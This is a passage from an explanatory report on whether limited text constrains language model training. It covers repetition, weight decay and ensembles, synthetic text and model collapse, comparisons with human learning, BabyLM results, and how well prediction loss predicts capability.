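Kim and colleagues expect the saving in text to hold for larger corpora. They repeated the experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and each time the full ensemble recipe needed at most a fifth as much text as the standard one. They then fitted a power law in the amount of text to each recipe's best losses. All three recipes had exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and irreducible losses between 1.89 and 1.96. If the true values are the same for every recipe, the recipes differ only in the coefficient, and the text needed falls by the same factor at any corpus size.

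This prediction depends on small differences between the curves, and four data points are too few to determine them because each curve has three constants. If the recipes share an irreducible loss but the ensemble's exponent is 0.23 and the standard recipe's is 0.24, a 5.17-fold saving at 200 million tokens shrinks to 3.3-fold at 10 trillion. If the exponents are swapped, the saving grows to 8.3-fold.

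The irreducible loss is even less certain. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens from the same public web collection. Their formula is similar in shape to Videau and colleagues'. It fitted their own runs with an average error of 0.008, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula, and fitted Kim's runs about as well. But its estimate of the irreducible loss is 0.31, far below Kim's estimates of about 1.9.

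The Compute-Data law and Kim's prediction could both be right, though they appear to conflict. Under the law, the value of unlimited repetition falls from about 23 times the unique text to about 10 times as the corpus grows from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, the range Kim's team tested. But Qin and colleagues compared repetition with a single pass, while Kim's standard recipe already repeats its text as often as is useful. Even if repetition loses most of its value on a large corpus, strong weight decay and ensembles could still match the standard recipe with a fifth of the text. The Compute-Data law doesn't cover ensembles.

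The evidence that repetition loses value is the stronger of the two. It comes from datasets of up to 30 billion tokens, nearly 20 times the size of Kim's largest, and a version of the law with a constant R* predicted held-out runs with about 40% more error. How fast the value falls is much less certain. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the law's constants imply that unlimited repetition would make the text worth about 12.5 trillion tokens, a quarter more. If Kim's fivefold saving also applied in full, the text would be worth more than 60 trillion. Both figures are such large extrapolations that the range between them mostly reflects how little is known.

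### Slowrun and other work on small datasets

In 2026, several teams looked for further ways to use compute to lower the loss of models trained on a small corpus. Some of this work builds on Slowrun, a benchmark that fixes the training data at 100 million tokens of web text, sets no limit on compute, and ranks methods by their loss on unseen text. The name is a contrast with speedruns, in which researchers try to reach a given loss as quickly as possible.

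Using a setup based on Slowrun, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that an earlier recipe could waste compute. That recipe came from a scaling law by Lovelace and colleagues (2026), which adds a penalty for overfitting but was fitted with the same weight decay at every scale. On 100 million tokens, the recipe's lowest loss was 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations, and more compute made the loss worse.

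Baron and colleagues instead measured the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of passes. Their rule is to raise the weight decay by 58% when the number of passes doubles and cut it by 45% when the unique text doubles. These settings delayed overfitting, but a single model's loss still rose eventually. The loss kept falling only with ensembles, to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and just under 3.20 at 10²⁰. When they compared several laws on their own runs and Kim's, a version of Lovelace's law with a term for ensembles beat the versions based on the Compute-Data law. All of these runs used at most 400 million unique tokens and models of about 1.2 billion parameters.

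The same study finds that training a second model for an ensemble becomes a better use of compute than putting more into the first at about 14,000 · U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens in the corpus. For 100 million tokens, that is 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, a small amount of compute. Ten times as much text raises the threshold about 80-fold. At 10 trillion tokens, it would be 7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 140 times what Grok 4 took to train. The exact number means little so far outside the experiments, but a very large corpus needs far more compute than a small one before ensembles help. Frontier developers today don't have enough compute to use many of the methods that work best in these studies.

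Xu and colleagues tested a method that takes less compute. They also trained their models to predict the next token from input in which some tokens were hidden at random, which discourages a model from memorizing exact passages. With strong weight decay already in place, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimated that the method was worth about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens. The gains on tests were less clear. The largest was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model's score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%.

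Diffusion language models also learn by filling in hidden tokens, which can be anywhere in a text, instead of predicting the next one. They tolerate far more repetition than ordinary models. Ni and colleagues predict that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss began to rise. In single-pass runs of up to 11 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, however, compute-optimal diffusion models needed two to five times as much text as ordinary ones for the same compute. Xu and colleagues suggest that the advantage of diffusion models on repeated text comes mostly from weak settings in the ordinary models. At the usual weight decay, a 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 on 100 million tokens, and an ordinary model reached 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary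 model reached 3.42.

An architecture can also add computation without adding parameters that might memorize the text. A recursive transformer does this by sending each token through the same block of the network many times. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026), a 404-million-parameter model that used its block 24 times averaged 63.93% on three language tests after training on 100 million words. The best standard model, with 1.2 billion parameters, averaged 63.47%. The gain is small, and a well-regularized standard model might close the gap, because the standard models used the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim's results suggest is far too low for so little text.

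*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that smaller batches, meaning less text per update, work better when text is repeated, in tests with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and a billion unique tokens. Default training settings chosen for abundant text therefore make repetition look less useful than it is, as they did in Kim's first experiments.

### Filtering or repeating

A developer with limited text also has to decide how much of it to throw away, since stricter filtering means more repetition.

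In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), models with 350 million parameters did better after 3.6 passes over 28 billion tokens of German text, strictly filtered to be information-rich, than after one pass over 100 billion tokens of varied text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which tested up to 32 passes over English web text, found instead that training once on all the unfiltered text beat repeating the strictly filtered part, and that a moderate filter with moderate repetition was probably better than either. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with a large amount of compute, not filtering at all can work best.

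These results are consistent if the best filter depends on the number of passes. At fewer than four passes, repetition does little harm, so a developer can filter strictly. With enough compute for dozens of passes, repeating the filtered text again adds so little that even mediocre new text helps more. This supports Patel and Han's doubt that the large gains from filtering in small runs would carry over to large ones. It also makes the usable stock of text depend on compute. A developer with enough compute might use much of the web text that the 2024 estimate excludes as too low in quality, though each token would help less.

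How much a fixed corpus yields also depends on the model's architecture. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* found that mixture-of-experts models overfit faster on repeated text than standard models, so they may be a poor choice for a developer who is short of text.

### Text written by models

What synthetic text adds depends on where the information in it comes from, even though the supply of tokens seems unlimited. For example, a program can generate endless strings of correctly nested brackets, and a model that trains on them may learn to track structure before it sees any language. Earlier studies reported that this method, called pre-pretraining, lowered the model's later loss on natural text.

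Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested pre-pretraining on bracket strings, patterns from simulated grids of cells, and other artificial data. With total compute fixed, it never beat training only on natural text. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text, repeating that text gave a lower loss than using any of the artificial data. They also traced one published gain to poorly chosen starting values for the parameters. With better values, pre-pretraining and ordinary training both improved, but ordinary training improved more and caught up.

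When pre-pretraining on artificial data was added on top of the normal compute budget, it did help with 50 million or 100 million natural tokens, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion. The largest test used a model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. The models also forgot most of what they had learned from the artificial data once training on language began. Mixing that data in throughout training might therefore work better, but it produced no significant gain when tested either.

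Paraphrases stay closer to the original text. Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document up to 16 times as questions, FAQs, mathematics problems or tables. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrasing clearly beat repeating the original text for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly lost to it above about 190 million. They conclude by extrapolation that paraphrasing is useless for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

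That conclusion may apply only to weak paraphrasers. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had learned from its own training set, so its paraphrases could pass some of that knowledge to a much smaller model, but less to a model closer to its own size. A more capable paraphraser might remain useful for larger models, though the experiments didn't test this. Other published results are more favorable. Qin and colleagues cite Maini and colleagues (2024), who found that rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times faster, and Kang and colleagues (2025), who reported speedups of 5 to 10 times when rephrased text made up about 30% of the mixture. These are savings in training time, so they don't show how far a fixed corpus can go when time is no constraint.

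Training on generated text can also make models worse. A model's output is a finite sample of what it has learned, so rare words, facts and styles may be missing from it. A new model trained only on that output cannot learn them from it, and its own output is narrower still. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, describe this decline, known as model collapse. It would be a serious problem for a developer who replaced human text with generated text for several generations of models in a row.

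The main reply is that developers have no reason to discard the human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) argue that adding generated text to the original text, instead of replacing the original, avoids the collapse. Kim and colleagues consider that paper the most optimistic on the question but point out that its comparisons held neither compute nor data equal.

In their own, more demanding test, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on the 200 million tokens, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on the generated and original text together. The new model matched the loss of 3.43 they had estimated for a single infinitely large model, well below the 3.57 of the best ordinary model of its size. The generated text can't have added facts about the world, since the first model had learned only from the original tokens. It must have helped the second model learn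 more from the same text, as an ensemble does. The experiment shows that generated text need not cause collapse, but it covers only one generation at a very small scale, so it doesn't show how many rounds a developer could run before the gains stop.

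## What human learning shows about the data and compute that are needed

Critics of the limit argument point to people, who learn to talk, read, reason and do new jobs on a tiny fraction of the text that language models use. If one kind of learner can do this, then not every learner needs the amounts that the equation gives. How much this argument proves depends on what people and models each learn, and on what people have besides text.

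### Text and compute in one human life

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that a child has heard about 50 million words by age five, when several studies find that children handle syntax much as adults do. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College website, gives a deliberately high estimate of 105 million words by age four, assuming that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. That is 72,000 words a day, about the length of a novel. At that rate, a person would have encountered about 790 million words by age 30, or roughly a billion tokens. At the first paper's rate, the total would be about 400 million tokens.

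For compute, the usual source is Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report on how much computing power it would take to match the brain. Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses its range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the middle of the range, 10¹⁵, gives 10²⁴ operations between birth and age 30.

| Learner | Tokens of language | Operations |
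|---|---|---|
| Person of 30 | up to 1 billion | 10²² to 10²⁶ |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-235B | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 405B | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Qwen3 processed 36,000 times as many tokens as the generous estimate for a person. The compute figures are much closer. The middle estimate of the brain's compute is less than twice Chinchilla's total, and Grok 4 used five times the highest estimate. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detailed behavior matters for thinking. But if the range is roughly right, developers already have enough compute for a learner as efficient as a person, but don't know how to build one.

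The refitted Chinchilla equation predicts a high loss for a learner with only a billion tokens. Even an infinitely large model that trained on each token once would have a loss of 2.88. A compute-optimal model with 300 million parameters and 7 billion tokens would reach the same loss, at a fifth the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

However, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) points out that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do. Human learning is therefore evidence that a learner can become generally competent without reaching Chinchilla's loss, though not that anyone could reach that loss with a billion tokens. This evidence of competence undermines the limit argument's assumption that each capability requires a certain loss.

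Models also know far more than people, and Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, notes that even a weak language model has broader knowledge than any individual. Qwen3 needed part of its 36 trillion training tokens to acquire that breadth. Human learning shows that a system can learn to reason and to do new work from much less data, but a model that had to know most of what is on the web would still need to read a great deal of it.

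### What people have besides text

The genome is too small to hold a trained network. This counts against the objection that a newborn is like a pretrained model, with most of the training already done by evolution and only the last part left to a lifetime of language. The genome contains about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections whose strengths correspond roughly to a model's parameters. Even if the whole genome were used to specify synapses, it could supply only one bit for every 17,000 of them. As plain text, 750 megabytes is fewer than 200 million tokens. *AI Learning Efficiency* adds that genes don't vary with the language a child will speak, so any inherited knowledge of language must apply to all languages.

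The genome could still carry a very good recipe, since a wiring plan and a learning rule take up little space. It could also give the learner useful biases. Newborns only minutes old, for example, prefer to look at face-like patterns. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that people may be better only at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world". If he is right, human data efficiency would be a poor guide to how much data a system needs to learn protein folding. Evolution tried its recipes on an enormous number of animals, which suggests that a good one may be hard to find, but that search doesn't add to the data each learner needs once the recipe exists.

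Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that language is only a small part of what a child takes in. In raw bits, what a young child sees is comparable to the training text of a large model. Gwern replies that raw bits are the wrong measure because most of what people see is repetitive and predictable. The comparison depends on how many tokens each second of experience counts as. A person of 30 has been awake for about 630 million seconds. That is about 19 billion tokens at 30 per second, the rate Epoch AI used for video, and 630 billion at 1,000 per second, which is still less than a fiftieth of Qwen3's training set. The person's total matches the training set only if one counts something close to the raw signal.

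Gwern also argues that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be hard to explain if the volume of sensory input were decisive. Training on images has so far done little for models' data efficiency. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, has a track that adds images. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in that track beat the organizers' own models in 2024, and that the only entry in 2025 also fell short. However, another paper at the same workshop reported better results, and the organizers suspect that the image data they supplied held entrants back. LeCun could also reply that these models have the wrong design, since he wants systems that predict an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel or word.

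Bodily experience may matter too. Transformer's reporter learned to drive in Florida with 50 hours of supervised practice, perhaps 1,500 miles, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. But a teenager has already spent years seeing and moving, and Waymo's cars may have driven far more than learning required. If LeCun is right about sensory experience, human learning is weaker evidence that an AI system could learn from little data of any kind. The supply of text would also matter less, though, because developers can record far more video than any child sees.

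Children also choose what to look at, try and ask about. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can improve exponentially with more data, while a passive one improves only as a power law, so choosing examples could explain the whole gap. Gwern doubts this explanation because children seem to choose badly. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and as a child he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit because he liked the sound. These examples don't settle the question, because an observer can't easily tell what a child is learning from repetition.

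Some ways of choosing what a model trains on seem to help it learn. Ordering BabyLM's text from simple to complex has not reliably improved results, but Bazin and colleagues report that using the model's own predictions to guide its training has a substantial effect. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track hid the words that its model was worst at predicting, so that the model practiced on those.

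Children may need fewer words than language models because parents and teachers simplify, explain and correct. The count of words children encounter already includes what these adults say, so teaching can explain the difference only if children learn more from those words than from others. BabyLM provides little support for this so far. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on grammar whether the text came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. In 2025 the BabyLM organizers trained a small GPT-2 model with a larger model correcting its writing. It averaged 54.1 on language tasks, while the same architecture trained on text alone averaged 55.4. A human teacher who knows the child may do much better. But if teaching does explain the human advantage, developers can try to give models more of it.

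### Models trained on child-sized corpora

The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, is the most direct test of current methods on human amounts of text. Its two main tracks limit the training text to 10 million or 100 million words, and since 2025 the rules have also limited entrants to about ten passes over that text (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

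| Test taker | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million words | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner | 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual adults | – | about 90% |
| Twenty adults combined | – | 96% |

Ten times as much text raised GPT-BERT's score by only five points. Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite when they argue that children must have inborn knowledge of grammar. On a test of these, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still take more data than people get. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organize the competition, are more positive. They write that models can learn robust generalizations about language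 from human-scale amounts of text, though not yet in ways that resemble how people learn.

The gap is larger outside grammar. Charpentier and colleagues report that the 2025 models fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. The organizers had hoped to test models by giving them instructions in a prompt, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn that way. They cite research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than a person encounters in 30 years. In the 100-million-word track, no 2025 entry beat the previous year's winner on language tasks.

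The latest scores show slow progress. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reproduce the public ranking for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. Their model, developed by an automated research system, led with an overall score of 42.25, and the best entry from another team scored 41.80. The ten models they list scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, below GPT-BERT's 81% in 2024, perhaps partly because entrants in 2024 could repeat the text as often as they liked. On a test of everyday physical common sense, the ten models scored between 36 and 41, and guessing would give 37.5.

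Edman and Fraser's model (*Qwenfant*, 2026) ranked first in the new multilingual track when they submitted it, scoring 11 points above their baseline. They used a larger model, split the text into characters, and had a large language model summarize and translate the training data. The last step makes the result weak evidence about learning from little text, because the large language model had learned from far more text.

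BabyLM models are also very small. The organizers' GPT-BERT model for the 100-million-word track has about 120 million parameters. Training it took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a millionth of the middle estimate for a human brain up to age 30. So the competition's results don't rule out that a network closer to the brain in size would learn much more from the same words.

### Very large networks trained on little data

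Gwern proposes that this is how brains work, though he labels the idea "unlikely". He puts the brain at very roughly 100 trillion parameters, nearly 600 times as many as GPT-3. He suggests that a language model quickly settles on the nearest solution that fits its training text, a mixture of memorized passages and shortcuts that works well on ordinary cases but fails on unusual ones. Training with large updates and strong measures against memorizing would keep throwing a very large network out of such solutions until it found one based on general rules. Gwern calls this catapulting. The network would remember little of its text and would perform badly for most of its training.

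The proposal draws on an effect called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic problems first memorizes the answers and fails on new problems. If training continues long enough, it sometimes learns the underlying rule and solves the new problems too. Gwern thinks catapulting would also explain why people forget their early childhood, why children develop in spurts, and why some people with extraordinary memories struggle with abstraction. These observations helped suggest the theory, so they only weakly confirm it.

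Gwern's full-scale design is a deep network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion. It would train on about 100 million varied, carefully filtered words, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. By the 6ND rule, ten passes with 100 trillion parameters would take about 8 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than Chinchilla used. Time could be a greater obstacle than total compute, because he expects the method to need many sequential steps, which a larger cluster can't speed up much.

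Gwern suggests testing the idea first on arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, train models of several sizes with ordinary and catapulting recipes, and compare how fast errors on those problems fall with scale. If errors fell faster for the catapulted models, that would support the theory even if those models were still worse overall. Researchers could then look inside the networks to see whether they had learned a real method of calculating. In image recognition, the theory predicts that even a small catapulted network could resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it. A failed test would be harder to interpret, because Gwern expects early attempts to look like failures and supporters could always blame the settings or too little training.

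The evidence so far is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that strong weight decay lets larger models keep improving on a fixed text, which fits Gwern's proposal. But their fitted curve levels off, and even an infinitely large model would gain only about as much as it would from doubling the text. For Gwern to be right, much larger networks would have to depart from that curve. Gülbahar and colleagues, who used ordinary weight decay, found that the best model size depends on the test. As models grew, grammar scores leveled off early, while scores on a test of knowledge about the properties of things rose for longer. On grammar, their 124-million-parameter recursive model beat a standard model ten times its size, so extra computation can sometimes help more than extra parameters.

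### Brain size and scaling laws

Some forecasters have used the brain to argue for a large data requirement. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020) used the brain to estimate how large a model would have to be and scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. Dewey built on her report and made a shorter estimate with his own numbers:

1. A second of brain activity is worth 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations.
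2. A model uses about 10 operations per parameter each time it runs, so one that does a second's worth of brain activity per run has 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters.
3. A model trained with the best use of compute must be about twice as large to match one trained until it stops improving, which raises the range to between 2 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁶.
4. Scaling laws like those of Kaplan's team then give a requirement of 10¹² to 10²⁶ data points.

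The result spans fourteen orders of magnitude, partly because Dewey allowed for tasks that give feedback much less often than predicting text does. He meant the figures as upper bounds, assumed no major improvement in algorithms, and later noted that he had not accounted for Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the same model sizes would need between 40 trillion and 400,000 trillion tokens. The lower figure is close to the size of Qwen3's training data, and the upper one is more than a thousand times the estimated stock of public text.

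The last step is open to dispute because it applies a scaling law for known methods to a model size taken from the brain. Brains are roughly that size and learn from about a billion tokens of language and a billion seconds of experience, so the scaling law greatly overestimates the data they need. The size is also uncertain. Dewey notes that the genome can't specify each synapse separately, so a model many orders of magnitude smaller than the brain might perform as well. A forecaster can reply that predictions have to assume known methods, which do follow the scaling law, but the estimate is then only an amount that would be enough, not a minimum.

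Humans become generally competent with about a billion tokens of language, together with their genetic inheritance, their senses and help from other people, so a physical system can learn from that much language. Human learning doesn't show how to build one or how long that will take. Alan Turing could have made the same argument in 1950, when he suggested educating a machine like a child, yet developers still train their models on trillions of tokens.

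## Whether a lower prediction loss measures capability

The Chinchilla equation predicts a model's loss, but developers care about what the model can do. To calculate how much data or compute a model would need to do scientific research, for example, a forecaster also needs a rule linking loss to research ability. The limit argument depends on such a rule existing but doesn't provide one. The most explicit attempt to provide one is the Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI set out in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*.

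### From loss to the length of a convincing text

The Direct Approach starts from a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge needs thousands of tokens to tell, the model must be good at whatever the text required. Barnett and Besiroglu define the model's k-performance as the average number of tokens the judge needs. In their chess example, the judge is a grandmaster who judges moves instead of tokens. If the grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognize the model's play, the model probably plays at about grandmaster level, because most games end sooner.

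A model's loss is the entropy of the text, which is its true randomness, plus a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If the irreducible loss E equals the entropy, the penalty is the excess loss, L − E. The excess loss is then also the average evidence per token that a perfect judge gets from human text that a human, not the model, wrote it, measured as a change in the natural log of the odds. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure must reach odds of nine to one, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence.

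Human judges miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor, s, the number of times more text a person needs than a perfect judge. In simplified form, the length of text is then

k = s · 2.2/(L − E)

Their full calculation also allows for judges who reach the wrong verdict, which lowers k by about a fifth.

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.156. A perfect judge would need about 14 tokens to tell Chinchilla's writing from a person's. A judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 700 tokens, the length of a short blog post.

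A forecaster can also run the calculation backwards. Suppose a model can do scientific research if a judge needs 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, to recognize its writing as a model's. With a slowdown of 50, the excess loss must fall to 50 · 2.2/10,000, or 0.011. The refitted equation gives the compute-optimal run that reaches this loss. The table shows the same calculation for a more perceptive judge and a less perceptive one.

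| Slowdown | Excess loss allowed | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0022 | 160,000 trillion | 1.5 × 10³⁴ |
| 50 | 0.011 | 1,900 trillion | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| 250 | 0.055 | 24 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

The top row requires more than 500 times the estimated stock of public text. The bottom row, which differs only in how observant the judge is, requires less text than Alibaba used for Qwen3 and less compute than xAI used for Grok 4. With DeepMind's original constants, the middle row would need about a hundred times as much compute and fifty times as much text. Doubling the length of text raises the compute about 49-fold.

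Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown or of the length that matters, so they averaged guesses from Epoch AI's staff. The central 70% of these guesses ran from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and from about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length. The resulting forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, covered dozens of orders of magnitude of compute. It gave some probability to amounts that developers had already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to adjust it to reflect that no such AI had appeared.

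They also proposed an experiment to narrow the range. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it. They would be rewarded for speed and for accurate confidence. Comparing the volunteers' speed with a perfect judge's would give the slowdown.

### Why the result is an upper bound

The Direct Approach assumes that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program can play Go brilliantly in a style that no human would use. Other ways of reaching human-level competence may therefore take less compute than imitating people. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post about the approach, presents it as an upper bound on how hard it is to train a model that can think reliably over long sequences. The post does not claim that developers will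 build transformative AI by copying human behavior. Better training methods could lower the compute needed further.

An upper bound can be far higher than a best guess. One estimate in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, puts a reasonable hard upper bound for transformative AI at about 10⁴⁰ operations and a central estimate at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵, with 2022 algorithms. So even if the middle row of the table is right, its 1,900 trillion tokens are enough but not necessarily required, and a shortage of text doesn't put the ability out of reach.

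Barnett and Besiroglu call the bound soft because it relies on the equation holding far beyond any training run that anyone has checked. The bound could also fail because imitating some text is easier than doing the work it describes. For example, a model might write a scientific paper with invented results that look as plausible as real ones. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for judges with tools and unlimited time, who could try to repeat the experiment. But the loss measures only how well the model predicts text, so a very low loss on papers would not guarantee that the model could make the discoveries they report.

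### People against models at predicting text

A lower loss doesn't always mean more ability, since even small language models were better than people at predicting text years ago without being more capable overall. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people with models in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They paid 60 people to guess each next token in random passages from a collection of web pages, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1,400 times smaller, scored higher than every participant. Practice barely helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

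The comparison is a little unfair to people, who don't know how a model's tokenizer splits words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. The guessing game also doesn't measure how much probability a player gives to the other options, which affects the loss.

They therefore ran a second experiment, in which 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small GPT-2 model. The participants said how likely each was, and the researchers used 1,640 of these comparisons to estimate people's loss. The estimated loss was higher than that of the small GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. This estimate is rough, because people are bad at expressing exact probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and they could choose from only 11 values.

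Oh and Linzen (2026), who study reading, also conclude that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers do. As the models have become better at prediction, their predictions have become less useful for explaining how people read.

Yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor must give the right probability to every plausible continuation. The predictor must therefore also predict details that hardly affect the writing's quality, such as a website's punctuation habits or which surname a reporter is about to mention. A model can greatly lower its loss by predicting such details without being able to plan an argument or solve a problem.

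Models achieved a lower loss than people long before they could do most human work, so matching the loss that people achieve does not make a model as capable as a person. The Direct Approach avoids this mistake by measuring how closely a model matches the true distribution of human text. Matching that distribution almost exactly is far harder than predicting text as well as a human reader does, and may even require more skill than any one writer has.

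### Predicting test scores from loss

Loss can still be a useful guide to ability among models that differ mainly in scale. Gadre and colleagues, who also studied overtraining, trained 104 models on three collections of web text and compared their losses with their error rates on standard tests. As the loss L fell, the average error fell along a simple curve:

error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are fitted constants, and this k is unrelated to the k used for text length in the Direct Approach. They fitted this curve and a scaling law for loss to small runs, then predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters that took 20 times as much compute to train. The table shows the gap between each predicted and actual error rate as a percentage of the actual rate. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most sensible ending to a short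 description.

| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 82% |

The average is far easier to predict than any single test, presumably because errors on different tests partly cancel. Even for the average, an accurate prediction required fairly large models in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the prediction error rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 tests from a list of 46 because a model with only 154 million parameters already scored at least ten points above chance on each.

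Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, bounced around, showed no trend, or got worse with scale. The relationship between loss and scores also depended on which text they used to measure the loss. On a conversational question-answering test, one training dataset looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and another looked better when they measured it on computer code.

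The two results are compatible. Gadre and colleagues predicted an average over tests that small models could already partly do, while Lourie, Hu and Cho counted every test separately, including those too hard for such models. Some of the missing trends may also appear with better data. One test of yes-or-no questions showed no apparent trend in one set of runs, but showed one in another set that covered a wider range of losses. The 39% therefore describes small models and the tests of the time, and is a poor estimate of how many abilities are unpredictable in principle.

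In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple predicted test accuracy directly from training compute, without using loss. They ran 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, they found that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of training compute, once they subtract the score expected from guessing. From runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, they predicted accuracy on twelve tests for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was two percentage points, but it was 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They argue that predicting loss first and then accuracy compounds the errors of both steps.

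This is good evidence that scores can be predictable for one recipe over a short extrapolation, but much weaker evidence for the long extrapolations in the limit argument. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, so their law can't predict when a model will start to succeed at a task.

Loss is harder to use for comparing models trained with different recipes. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of 18 reasoning models on 10 million tokens of web text and checked whether it ranked them in the same order as six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They then gave the models step-by-step solutions written by stronger models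 and measured how well each model predicted them, including how often its top choice was right and how uncertain it was. A combination of 80 such measures reached a correlation of 0.81, even on tests left out of the fitting.

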